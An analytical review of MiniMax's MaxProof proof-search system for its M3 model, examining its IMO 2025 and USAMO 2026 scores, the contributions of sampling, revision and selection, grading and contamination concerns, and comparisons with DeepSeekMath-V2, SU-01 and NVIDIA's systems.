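The best of M3's first 32 proofs was worth 1 point. The best score rose to 5 after the first round and to 7 after the fourth. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to PATCH revisions that expanded "a hand-waved induction step". They don't include the earlier drafts, so the exact gap is unknown, but the submitted proof shows what a complete induction step requires.

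The induction shrinks the triangle. If one of the *n* lines runs along a side, removing that line and the points on it leaves a triangle with *n* − 1 points along each side, which the other *n* − 1 lines still cover. The removed line was parallel to a side, so it wasn't sunny, and the number of sunny lines stays the same. Repeating this brings any triangle down to *n* = 3, which has few enough points (six) to check by hand.

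This works only if one of the lines runs along a side. A draft that removed a line and applied the induction hypothesis without showing this would have a serious gap, because removing any other line doesn't leave a smaller triangle. The submitted proof closes the gap by counting the points on the triangle's outline. There are 3*n* − 3 of them, and a line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two. If no line ran along a side, *n* lines could cover at most 2*n* of these points, which is too few when *n* is 4 or more. For *n* = 4, the lines could cover at most 8 of the 9 points.

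The submitted proof is candidate 80, from round 7, although the archive already contained a 7-point proof after round 4. The stopping rule is a likely reason for the three extra rounds, which took 144 calls. If M3's verifier gave the earlier proof a perfect score, the search still needed a second perfect proof. The verifier may instead have mistakenly given the earlier proof a lower score, and candidate 80 could then be a revision of it. Chen and colleagues report the best score after each round but not each candidate's fitness, so either explanation is possible.

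The first batch of candidates is numbered 0 to 31, and each round adds eight, so candidate 80 is the first of round 7. If the numbers follow the order of the algorithm, which runs PATCH before REWRITE, M3 produced candidate 80 by applying PATCH to that round's first parent.

Evan Chen, who did not write the MaxProof paper, uses the same induction in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025). For *n* = 3, he needs only two cases, depending on whether a line runs along a side. M3's proof rules out two sunny lines by listing nine possible positions for the remaining line, and it contains two small mistakes. The first is the statement that any three collinear grid points lie on the triangle's sloping side. The other two sides also have three points each, but the mistake is harmless because those sides aren't sunny either. The second is that the list omits lines that miss all six points. Such a line can't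 work, because the two sunny lines would then have to cover all six points, and they can cover at most four. Each mistake would take one sentence to fix, but if M3's verifier had already rated the proof perfect, the search would not have revised it again.

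## What scores did it reach, and which steps produced the gains?

Revision turned a 1-point proof into a complete one on Problem 1 of IMO 2025, but it helped much less on the other problems. On seven of the 12 contest problems, M3's best proof at the end of the search scored no higher than the best of its first batch of 32. Five of these already had full marks, and the other two stayed at 0 and 6 points.

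### M3 without search

Chen and colleagues first compared M3 with three leading models of June 2026 on two benchmarks, without search. IMOProofBench asks for full proofs, which GPT-5.4 graded. IMOAnswerBench asks for final answers, which another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked.

| Average score out of 100 | M3 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMOProofBench | 67.40 | 65.85 | 75.71 | 90.85 |
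| IMOAnswerBench | 81.56 | 79.90 | 90.00 | 90.60 |

M3 finished slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 and about 8 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on both answers and proofs. The best model, GPT-5.5, led M3 by 9 points on answers and 23 on proofs, the skill that MiniMax had trained three experts to improve.

Chen and colleagues don't show how much that training helped. They give no score on either benchmark for M3 without the experts or for the previous model, M2.7. All their evidence about what produced the gains concerns the search.

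### With and without search

With one attempt per problem, M3 scored 27 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 26 on USAMO 2026. With MaxProof, it scored 35 and 36. Chen and colleagues say both scores exceed the human gold-medal threshold. These gains of 8 and 10 points required up to 681 model calls per problem instead of one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that search helps more when the model has more room to improve. This is little more than a guess, because it rests on two contests with nearly the same room for improvement (15 points on the IMO and 16 on the USAMO).

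The MaxProof paper compares M3 only with itself on the contests. M3 is the only model on LLM Stats' online leaderboard *USAMO 2026*, where it ranks first. GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.24%, or about 40 points, on the same six problems in March, according to Enterprise DNA's account of a test by MathArena, an evaluation platform at ETH Zurich.

For each problem, Chen and colleagues also report the highest score of any proof in the archive after each round. They call this the oracle best because the search has no access to the true scores. The table below gives the oracle best at four stages, followed by the score of the proof that M3 submitted and the round in which M3 wrote it. Round 0 is the first batch.

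| Problem | First 32 proofs | After round 1 | After round 4 | After round 10 | Submitted | Written in round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| IMO 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| IMO 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| IMO 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| IMO 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **IMO total** | **24** | **32** | **34** | **35** | **35** | |
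| USAMO 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| USAMO 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| USAMO 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| USAMO 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| USAMO 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| USAMO 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **USAMO total** | **36** | **36** | **36** | **40** | **36** | |

Chen and colleagues write that nine of the 12 problems reached 7 points by round 4, but their table shows only eight. The ninth, Problem 4 of the IMO, reached 7 in round 9 according to the table and in round 10 according to the notes beside it. They also describe a sharp rise over the first two rounds of revision, but no score changed in the second.

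### Sampling, revision and selection

The totals show roughly how much each of three steps contributed to the gain: writing 32 proofs instead of one, revising them, and choosing which to submit.

| | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 | 24 (−3) | 36 (+10) |
| Best after revision | 35 (+11) | 40 (+4) |
| Submitted | 35 (0) | 36 (−4) |

Revision accounts for the whole gain on the IMO, but on the USAMO it improved only one problem, by 4 points, and the final tournament lost all 4. A perfect selector could have scored 36 on the USAMO from the first batch alone, the same as the full search.

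Chen and colleagues write that sampling 32 proofs per problem would raise the score by far less than 10 points. But on the USAMO, the best of those 32 proofs raised it by exactly 10, which undercuts one of the paper's main arguments for the method.

They could still be right about a system without a perfect selector, such as M3, whose tournament might have chosen badly from the first batch. Revision can also help without raising the best score, because choosing a correct proof is easier when the archive contains five than when it contains one. Running the tournament on the first batch alone would test this, but Chen and colleagues report no such test. In their blog post, they give sampling more credit and name the first 32 proofs and revision as the two main sources of the gains.

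The first batch's USAMO total of 36 depends on Problem 6, where the paper is inconsistent. The table lists a 7-point proof in the first batch. According to the notes, M3 reached 7 points by round 4, by completing a long case analysis, and the search stopped there, but the submitted proof is labeled "Round 7". If the notes are right about when the first complete proof appeared, the best proof in the first batch earned 0 to 6 points. The batch total would then be 29 to 35, so sampling would add 3 to 9 points instead of 10, and a perfect selector would need some revision to reach 36.

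### How can one attempt beat the best of 32?

On the IMO, M3's single attempts scored 27, three points more than the best of its first 32 proofs for each problem. This is unlikely if both come from the same model under the same conditions. The single attempt at a problem would then be a 33rd try, as likely as any other to be the best, so the chance that it beats the other 32 is at most 1 in 33, or about 3%. The chance of this happening on at least one of the six problems is at most 18%. The chance of a higher total is smaller still, because the single attempts would also have to come close to the best of 32 on the other problems.

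Chen and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy, which may come from a difference in output limits. They allowed 512,000 tokens per answer on the two benchmarks and 256,000 in the search, but don't give the limit for the single contest attempts. If it was 512,000, M3 may have finished arguments that the search would have cut off. The prompt could also have differed.

Grading may also explain this. If one judge graded the single attempts, while the proofs in the archive received the lower of two grades, the archive would look worse than it was. MiniMax may also have graded only some of the archive, such as the proofs with the highest fitness, and missed a better one. Or the table may contain an error, since it does not match the notes on two other problems.

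Luck could matter too, especially if MiniMax reported a single run or the best of several. If M3 has an even chance of solving each of three of the six problems, and gets 0 on those it fails to solve, its total has a standard deviation of about 6 points. For this reason, *Proof or Bluff* (2025), MathArena's study of the 2025 USAMO, had each model attempt every problem four times. Chen and colleagues don't say how many runs lie behind the 27 and the 26, or give scores for individual problems.

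MiniMax could probably have avoided the issue without generating any new proofs. Finding the best of the first 32 proofs for each problem requires grading them all, and averaging those grades would have given a one-shot score under the same settings as the search.

The mistake, if there is one, may understate MaxProof's gain. An average attempt can't score higher than the best one, so if the total of 24 is correct, M3's average under the search's settings is at most 24. The search would then have gained at least 11 points on the IMO, not 8.

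### What revision did on the IMO

Eight of the 11 points gained from revision came in round 1, which takes 48 model calls per problem. Two more came in round 4 and one in round 9 or 10. With a perfect selector, the search would have scored 32 if stopped after one round of revision and 34 if stopped after four.

Chen and colleagues credit PATCH, which repairs listed errors, with the gains on Problems 1, 3 and 5, which total 9 points. This suggests that M3's first attempts often had the right idea but were missing a step. They credit REWRITE, which tries a different route, with the last point on Problem 4, and don't explain the other point gained there.

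Problem 3 illustrates the kind of step involved. The task is to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is never more than *cn* for any function *f* on the positive whole numbers where *f*(*a*) always divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*). The answer is 4. The best of the first 32 proofs earned 5 points. According to Chen and colleagues, one PATCH then completed "a Dirichlet-style argument", a reference to Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

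The submitted proof uses Dirichlet's theorem to limit what the set *P* of primes *p* with *f*(*p*) > 1 can be. If *p* is in *P*, then *f*(*b*) and *b* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*, for every *b*. Suppose *P* is finite and contains an odd prime *p*. By the theorem, infinitely many primes *q* leave remainder 2 when divided by *p*, so at least one of them is outside *P* and has *f*(*q*) = 1. But *f*(*q*) must also leave remainder 2 when divided by *p*, which is impossible. So *P* is empty, infinite or just {2}, and the proof can handle each of these cases. A draft without this step could have the right answer and most of the structure, but it would not justify excluding the other cases.

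The submitted proofs for Problems 1, 4 and 5 come from rounds 7, 10 and 7, respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that M3 needs a lot of computation to reach full marks even on fairly routine problems. Their table supports this for Problem 4, but the archive already contained a complete proof of Problem 5 after round 1 and of Problem 1 after round 4. It also contained a complete proof of Problem 3 after round 1, yet the search continued until round 9.

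The rule requiring two perfect proofs probably caused these delays. Much of the computation went into confirming solutions, and a more accurate verifier could have confirmed them sooner.

These figures don't show whether revision works better than writing more proofs. The search produces up to 112 proofs per problem, so the fair comparison is with 112 independent attempts, not 32. By the same reasoning as before, eight more independent attempts would beat the best of 32 on a given problem at most 8 times in 40 (20%), or an average of at most 2.4 improvements over 12 problems.

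Round 1 of revision also adds eight proofs per problem, and it improved the best score on four problems. This is a good sign, but if eight fresh attempts had a 20% chance of beating the best of the first 32 on every problem, they would improve four or more scores about a fifth of the time. The true chance must have been lower on easy problems, where the first 32 attempts almost always include a perfect proof. The comparison is not very informative over all ten rounds, because 80 fresh attempts could beat the best of the first 32 up to 71% of the time.

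### Problem 6 of the IMO

M3 lost 7 points on the IMO, all on Problem 6, and 6 points on the USAMO, across Problems 2 and 3. The task in the IMO problem is to find the fewest non-overlapping rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column of a 2,025 by 2,025 grid. M3 answered 4,048, but the correct answer is 2,112.

The submitted proof goes wrong in its first paragraph. It claims that one can reorder the rows and columns so that the uncovered squares lie on the diagonal, without changing the number of tiles needed. But a tile that covers two neighbouring rows is no longer a rectangle if those rows move apart. For the diagonal arrangement, M3's formula of 2*n* − 2 tiles is correct, which gives 6 tiles for a 4 by 4 grid. A different arrangement needs only 5. Here each letter marks a tile, and the dots are the uncovered squares:

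```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Chen and colleagues attribute this failure to a limit of the base model, not of the search. The first batch apparently contained no useful idea, and every proof in the archive scored 0. Still, REWRITE is meant to find different approaches, and it could be used up to 40 times here. Neither the revisions nor the summaries of other proofs helped M3 move beyond worthless arguments.

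M3's verifier did better than its proof writer. Chen and colleagues report that the search continued for ten rounds, so at most one of the 104 proofs in the archive had full marks from all four checks when the last round began. All 104 deserved 0, so the strict scoring rule prevented nearly all the false positives it was meant to prevent. This didn't raise the score, because MaxProof always submits a proof and cannot report that it found no solution.

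### Problem 3 of the USAMO

On this geometry problem, the best proof scored 6 points in the first batch and never improved. Chen and colleagues explain that one judge gave it 7, but the other gave it 6 because a step seemed insufficiently justified. The lower grade counts, so the score stayed at 6.

They treat this as a disagreement that the search could not resolve. But if the step needed more explanation, a PATCH could have added it, provided that M3's verifier reported the problem. Chen and colleagues don't identify the step, so it is hard to know who was right. The submitted proof, from round 5, relies on long coordinate calculations and leaves several of them to the reader. It also has two algebra slips, −1 in place of −½ and a missing factor of 2, but the lines that follow use the correct values.

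### A 2-point proof beats a 6-point proof

Problem 2 of the USAMO was the only problem on which M3 submitted a proof worse than its best. In the problem, Annie starts with a row of powers of 2. On each turn, she replaces two neighbouring numbers with a power of 2 greater than either, until one number remains. She wins if that number is less than four times the original sum, and the question is whether she can always win.

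For seven rounds, no proof scored more than 2 points. In round 8, a REWRITE produced a proof that scored 6, but M3 submitted a 2-point proof from round 1. The selection loss (the best score in the archive minus the score of the submitted proof) was therefore 4 points.

In the submitted proof, Annie always merges the pair whose larger number is smallest and writes the smallest number the rules allow. The proof is meant to show that the sum of the row never exceeds twice the smallest power of 2 that is at least the original sum. That would be enough to win, but the argument has a basic logical error.

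Suppose the row starts as six 1s. The original sum is 6, so the limit is 16. If Annie merges from left to right, she reaches the row 8, 1, 1, which has a sum of 10. Replacing 8 and 1 with 16 would bring the sum to 17, over the limit. M3's argument is supposed to show that no move can do this. With these numbers, the argument goes from 7 > 6 and 6 ≤ 7 to the false conclusion that 7 > 7, which is the contradiction the proof needs.

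Annie's strategy would avoid this move because it merges the two 1s first. But the argument never uses that strategy, so if the argument were valid, merging in any order would work. That is false, because continuing from left to right turns the six 1s into 32, which is above the winning limit of 24.

Chen and colleagues blame the tournament, writing that M3 chose the weaker proof for its style and ranked several lower-scoring proofs above the better one. The second claim doesn't fit the four-proof knockout they describe, where a proof is out after one defeat and so can't lose directly to several others. The 6-point proof may instead have missed the top four because M3's verifier gave it a low fitness score.

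If the proof lost a match, M3 needs a better way of comparing proofs, but if it never entered the tournament, M3 needs more accurate fitness scores or a larger final. Chen and colleagues plan to try larger tournaments and different prompts for the comparisons. Publishing the four finalists and their fitness scores would show which change is more likely to help.

On the other 11 problems, M3 submitted a proof as good as the best in the archive, though some of these choices were trivial. Every candidate for IMO Problem 6 scored 0, so any choice would have tied for best. On USAMO Problems 4 and 5, the search had at least two proofs that M3's verifier rated perfect when it stopped after the first batch. If most of the finalists were correct, even a random pick would usually have earned full marks. Chen and colleagues don't report how many proofs in each archive were correct.

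### Comparisons that would isolate each step

The paper reports results for M3 with the full search and with no search, but not with only part of the search. Several of the missing comparisons would need few new model calls because they would reuse proofs MiniMax already has.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The average score of the first 32 proofs | How well M3 does in one attempt under the search's settings |
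| The usual tournament, held on the first batch only | How much revision adds to the submitted score |
| 112 independent proofs, with the same checks and tournament | Whether revision beats more sampling |
| 80 revisions by PATCH alone, and 80 by REWRITE alone | Whether the search needs both |
| One check per proof, or the average of four | Whether taking the lowest score helps the search |
| The same archive with a random finalist, the highest fitness score, or the tournament | How much the tournament adds |
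| The same search with M3 before its proof training | How much of the result comes from the three experts |

NVIDIA's team found in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that combining judges' scores with direct comparisons between proofs worked best. MaxProof also combines them, so its design has some outside support, but that study didn't test M3's verifier or its tournament.

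MiniMax would also need to repeat each comparison, preferably on more than 12 problems. A gain of 8 points is only slightly more than the value of one problem, and on the USAMO a different result in a single tournament could have raised the total from 36 to 40.

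## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

MiniMax graded M3's contest proofs much as it had graded proofs in training. According to its release notes for M3, MiniMax put each proof into a standard format and then had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade it, both at high reasoning effort.

MiniMax tested M2 with the same judge it had used in training, and it may have repeated that mistake with M3. Chen and colleagues don't name the frontier models that scored M3's training proofs, so they may have included GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded M3's test proofs. If so, M3 was trained to write proofs that score well with a model that later graded its test.

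GPT-5.4 was the only grader on IMOProofBench. If it was also one of the training judges, M3's score could be too high. GPT-5.5's score could also be too high if GPT-5.4 favours the style of a model from its own company.

### The expert review

The best evidence that the contest marks aren't inflated comes from human experts, who reviewed the submitted proofs one problem at a time. Chen and colleagues report that all nine proofs with 7 points, five from the IMO and four from the USAMO, were complete and correct.

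MaxProof doesn't say how many experts took part, whether any came from outside the project, whether they already knew the models' marks, or how they marked the proofs. An expert who knows that two models gave a proof full marks may read it less suspiciously than one who has to choose a mark. MaxProof also gives no expert marks for the other three proofs. On USAMO Problem 3, where one model gave 7 points and the other gave 6, an expert could have settled whether the disputed step needed more explanation.

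Chen and colleagues conclude from the review that the training verifier has the low false-positive rate they wanted. But the experts confirmed marks given by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a different set-up. Nine proofs are also too few to establish a low rate. Even if a quarter of the proofs with full marks were flawed, nine chosen at random would all be correct about 7.5% of the time.

The experts were less impressed by the style. They thought the exhaustive case analysis in the proofs for IMO Problems 1, 4 and 5 missed the essential structure of the problems. The opening of the proof for Problem 4 illustrates this. The problem concerns an infinite sequence in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. For example, 12 would be followed by 6 + 4 + 3 = 13. M3 first shows that every term must be a multiple of 6, because otherwise the terms would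 keep shrinking forever. It deals separately with odd numbers, multiples of 4, and numbers that are twice an odd number, and it splits the last group in two. All these cases are correct, but they don't show why 6 is special. A half, a third and a sixth add up to 1, so a number like 18 is followed by itself (9 + 6 + 3 = 18). M3 reaches this fact only later, in the last of three further cases.

Chen and colleagues blame the cautious reward for this style, which is plausible. But M3 may have argued this way before its proof training, and they show no earlier proofs for comparison. They also write that GPT-5.5 can already produce concise, insightful solutions to such problems in one attempt, but the only evidence they cite is a table of average scores, which doesn't measure style.

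### Checking two of the proofs

Problem 2 of the IMO is a good test of the graders because M3 solved it with more than a page of algebra, where a wrong sign could easily go unnoticed. Two circles of different sizes cross at *A* and *B*, and the task is to prove that a certain line touches the circle through *B* and two other points, *E* and *F*. M3 puts the centres of the first two circles at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and expresses everything else in terms of their radii, *r* and *R*. The line touches the third circle if its distance from that circle's centre equals the radius. M3 writes this condition as an equation and shows that it always holds.

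The algebra is correct, and a numerical example illustrates the result. If the original circles have radii of 3 and 4 and their centres are at (0, 0) and (5, 0), then *B* is (1.8, −2.4), *E* is (2.4, −1.8) and *F* is (2.6, −3.2). The circle through these points has its centre at (2.5, −2.5) and a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The line passes through (3, −1) with a slope of −7. Its distance from the centre is also 1/√2, so it is tangent to the circle.

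The write-up is less tidy than the argument. In one place, M3 breaks off a formula, adds a question mark and starts again with "Actually". It also refers to a derivation of one formula "below" that it never gives explicitly, although the formula follows from two others in the proof. The standard formatting before grading may have removed the false start, so the two grading models may have seen a cleaner text than M3 wrote.

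It is also unclear when M3 wrote this proof. In their notes on the search, Chen and colleagues describe it as one of the first 32 candidates, but they label the printed proof as candidate 34, from round 1. If these are two different proofs, the experts may have reviewed one that is not in the paper.

The proof for Problem 3 of the IMO is correct too. After the step that uses Dirichlet's theorem, the only difficult case is when 2 is the only prime *p* for which *f*(*p*) is greater than 1. M3 shows that *f*(*n*) is then 1 for every odd *n*, and a power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 for every even *n*. If 2ʲ is the largest power of 2 dividing an even *n*, then the largest power of 2 dividing 3ⁿ − 1 is 2ʲ⁺², which is four times as large. So *f*(*n*) is at most 4*n*. For *n* = 4, for example, 3⁴ − 1 is 80, or 16 × 5, so *f*(4) is at most 16.

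To show that no constant below 4 works, M3 defines a function that reaches this limit, with *f*(*n*) = 1 for odd *n*, *f*(2) = 4, and *f*(*n*) = 2ʲ⁺² for all other even *n*. It then checks that this function meets the problem's condition. The tightest case is *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, where *f*(4) = 16 has to divide 2⁴ − 4¹⁶. It does, because 2⁴ is 16 and 4¹⁶ is a multiple of 16.

These two proofs support the experts' verdict. The proof for Problem 1 is also sound, apart from its two small mistakes. A strict marker could take off a point for them, and losing one point would have changed the medal in this contest.

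### Did the verifier have the official solutions?

The published outline of the verifier's prompt has a slot for a reference solution, although the search algorithm supplies none. MiniMax may have filled the slot only in training, but neither the paper nor the blog post makes this clear, and the paper's Hugging Face discussion page had no comments in June 2026.

If the slot contained the official solution during the contests, M3 had help that no contestant gets. The verifier could compare a proof with the solution and write in its critique that the answer should be 2,112, or that a certain lemma is missing. PATCH would then use this critique to revise the proof. The hint could also spread to other proofs through the summaries that M3 reads during later revisions.

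The results suggest that the verifier didn't have the reference solutions during the search. On Problem 6 of the IMO, M3 submitted a proof from round 5 with the wrong answer, 4,048. A verifier that knew the correct answer would probably have reported the error after the first batch, and later proofs would have used the right number. On Problem 2 of the USAMO, no proof scored more than 2 points for seven rounds, although a reference solution would have contained a complete argument. This evidence is not conclusive, since the prompt could have told the verifier not to reveal the solution.

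M3's verifier rejected nearly all of the worthless proofs for Problem 6. That is impressive if it had to find their errors by itself, but if it was given the reference solution, it could have rejected them just by comparing the final answers.

### Had M3 seen the problems before?

MiniMax kept both contests out of the reinforcement-learning data, but Chen and colleagues don't mention doing the same for pretraining, the much larger first stage in which a model learns from general text. MiniMax says M3's training data is on the order of 100 trillion tokens but doesn't say when it stopped collecting the data.

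Contestants sat the IMO papers on 15 and 16 July 2025 (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2025 results*, 2025). M3 came out more than ten months later, so its training data could easily have included published solutions, such as Evan Chen's 2025 notes. This risk is lower for the USAMO, which the Mathematical Association of America scheduled for 21 and 22 March 2026 (*2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined*, 2026), only ten weeks before M3's release. Discussions of the problems could still have entered the last part of the training data.

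M3's early attempts don't look like recited solutions. Problem 1 of the IMO is one of the contest's more routine problems, and complete solutions were online, yet the best of M3's first 32 proofs earned only 1 point. M3 also failed to recall the answer to Problem 6. If memory had played a large part, M3 should have done better on the older contest, but its single attempts scored almost the same on the two contests (27 and 26). This last comparison is weak, because the contests may differ in difficulty.

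Remembering only the answer would also help M3 and would be harder to detect. For example, someone who knows that the constant in Problem 3 is 4 already knows which upper bound to prove and can look for a function that reaches it. MiniMax could test this by asking M3 for the answers with no time to reason, then comparing its success rate with its rate on new problems of similar difficulty.

### The medal thresholds

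M3 scored 35 points on the 2025 IMO. That is exactly the gold-medal cutoff in the contest's official table, IMO's *Results*, although Chen and colleagues write that M3 exceeded it. Of the 630 contestants, 72 won gold, including three from the British team who had the same marks as M3 on every problem: 7 points on each of the first five and 0 on the last.

With one point less, M3 would have had a silver medal instead of gold. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 missed gold by one point in 2024, when they scored 28 points together (Google DeepMind, 2025) and the cutoff was 29. M3's single attempts without search scored 27 points, which would have earned bronze, one point short of silver, so search raised M3 by two medal classes.

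The USAMO has no fixed gold threshold. According to MAA's *2025 USAMO Awardees* (2025), gold goes to at least about the top 6% of competitors, so the score needed depends on how everyone else does that year. M3's 36 points may well have been enough in 2026, but Chen and colleagues give no cutoff to support the claim.

### What 12 problems can show

M3 got full marks on 9 of the 12 problems. If the 12 were a random sample of olympiad problems, a standard 95% confidence interval for M3's success rate would run from about 47% to 91%. That range includes both a system that fails on half of such problems and one that fails on one in ten. The interval doesn't account for the chance that M3 would score differently on the same problems in another run.

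This second kind of chance matters a great deal on the IMO. M3 scored no points on Problem 6, so it needed full marks on the other five to reach the 35 points required for gold. If it had an independent 90% chance of full marks on each of those five, it would reach gold in 59% of runs. With a 95% chance on each, it would do so in 77%. On Problem 4, the archive had no complete proof until round 9 or 10, the last two rounds allowed. If that search had ended with its earlier 6-point proof, M3's total would have been 34.

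In the release notes, MiniMax gives the number of runs for several other tests, such as four for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but not for M3's contest scores. It compares M3's contest score, which comes from a long search, with the closed models' average scores over several single attempts. This favours M3, and a fairer comparison would run the same search with each of the other models.

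MiniMax may also have run the contests more than once. The output limit for M3's contest evaluation is 512,000 tokens in the release notes, but Chen and colleagues report a limit of 256,000 for the search. Either one figure is wrong, or there were at least two runs with different settings. If there were, readers would need the scores from every run, because reporting only the best one would make M3 look better than it is.

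Repeating the search would not be expensive. A full search with calls of moderate length would cost roughly $25 per problem, so one more run of both contests would cost about $300. Ten runs would show how often M3 reaches 35. They would also show whether the odd IMO result, where single attempts scored 27 but the best of the first 32 proofs scored only 24, was just bad luck.

### Tests by others

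In June 2026, LLM Stats listed M3's 36 points on the USAMO as self-reported and had no verified result from any model on that contest. MiniMax describes its grading as aligned with MathArena's, but it ran the evaluation itself.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested M3 independently, but on professional tasks and factual questions, not proofs. M3 attempted only 30.9% of the factual questions, the lowest share among comparable models. M3 often declines to answer when it may be wrong, but MaxProof doesn't allow it to decline.

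Other researchers could repeat the search with M3's public weights, leaving out reference solutions and running each problem several times. Experienced olympiad markers could then grade the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. The 2026 IMO would be a good choice of contest because it took place more than five weeks after M3's release, from 10 to 20 July according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Any version of the weights from before those dates can't have been trained on the published solutions, but M3.1 Flash, released in October, could have been.

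## How do other systems train and search for proofs in ordinary language?

Several other groups have built systems that write proofs in prose, check them with a language model and revise the ones that fail. MaxProof's main precursor is DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in November 2025. NVIDIA's system, from September 2026, is the best documented. Official IMO graders marked its proofs at the 2026 contest.

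### Where the training grades come from

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random selection of them. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to predict these scores without a reference solution. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and expert scores. The verifier then graded proofs written by a second model, the generator.

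MiniMax's reward for M3's proofs relied on outside models and on rubrics that a model drafted from human solutions, with no human marks. This is much less work than DeepSeek's approach of having experts mark proofs. But DeepSeek kept some of the experts' marks out of training, so it could measure how well its verifier agreed with people.

Other groups can now use DeepSeekMath-V2 as a ready-made grader. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* to train SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters, about a fourteenth of M3's total. SU-01 uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. They first trained it to imitate 338,000 solutions, assessments and repairs by another DeepSeek model. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the last stage, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored each whole proof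 1 or 0.

Li and colleagues tested the model after every stage, which MiniMax did not report doing for M3. These are SU-01's scores without search on the two halves of IMOProofBench and on a test of final answers:

| After this stage | Easier proofs | Harder proofs | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.8% | 6.2% | 69.2% |
| Imitation | 57.6% | 14.8% | 59.8% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 76.7% | 25.2% | 77.2% |
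| Rewards for whole proofs | 77.1% | 38.1% | 77.5% |

Grading whole proofs raised scores only on the harder proofs, by 13 points. This is good outside evidence for the kind of training MiniMax gave M3, but the last stage also included repair exercises and repeated practice on rare successes, which may account for some of the gain.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes how NVIDIA trained two specialists from a far larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. The first learned by imitating 414,890 examples built from proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. More than half of these examples are assessments of proofs. The second was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the original model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Such problems are useful because a group of attempts will usually contain both good and bad proofs.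 The reward follows DeepSeek's design, without the part for self-assessment.

NVIDIA published Nemotron-Cascade 2 in March 2026. It is the same size as SU-01, but Li and colleagues count about 26.6 million training examples for it, nearly 80 times as many as for SU-01. In their test without search, it scored 52.9% on IMOProofBench and SU-01 scored 57.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to Nemotron-Cascade 2 because its examples also cover programming, chat and tool use.

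In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang published a procedure that requires no training and can be used with any capable model. The model writes a solution, checks it, and revises it in response to the reported errors. Using commercially available models, the procedure reached gold-medal level on the IMO 2025 problems. Li and colleagues, who built SU-01's search on the same pattern, cite it as evidence that single attempts, and even the best of many, can fall far short of what a model achieves with checking and revision. Huang and Yang's result also makes the missing test of M3 without its proof training more important, because search alone can evidently achieve a lot.

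### Keeping the grader honest

DeepSeek guards against invented flaws with a second check, which it calls meta-verification. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek trained a model on those ratings to judge whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. This model's rating counts towards the verifier's reward.

The generator has to assess its own work too. After each proof it writes a critique in the verifier's format and gives itself a score. Its reward is

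$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76 \cdot R_Y + 0.24 \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}})$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the text has the required layout and 0 otherwise. $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-critique. A worthless proof that the generator rates as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate admission of failure earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore loses reward by overrating its proof, whereas MaxProof rewards its Proof Expert for the proof alone.

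As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot. DeepSeek therefore kept retraining the verifier on new proofs, while MiniMax left its training verifier unchanged. In the last two rounds, DeepSeek replaced human marks with labels from repeated critiques, each checked by meta-verification. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every critique misses a flaw, the flawed proof gets the label 1 and the verifier learns to accept it, so this method has the same weakness as MaxProof's three judges.

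Some of DeepSeek's measurements are circular in the way that misled MiniMax in the M2 cycle, because DeepSeek's own final verifier graded the proofs. This applies to its comparison of the generator with other models on 91 competition problems, and to its measurement of the benefit of repeated revision on 31 more. The contest results are better evidence because experts graded them.

SU-01 has the lightest protection. Before grading, a filter replaces malformed or badly repetitive texts with a fixed fallback answer, much like the first layer of MaxProof's training verifier. A single judge then does the grading. A similar setup failed in the M2 cycle, but Li and colleagues report no such failure. Their judge was trained for the task, while MiniMax's may not have been. Their run was also short. It had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, only some of which used graded proofs, whereas MiniMax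 found its worst examples between steps 200 and 250.

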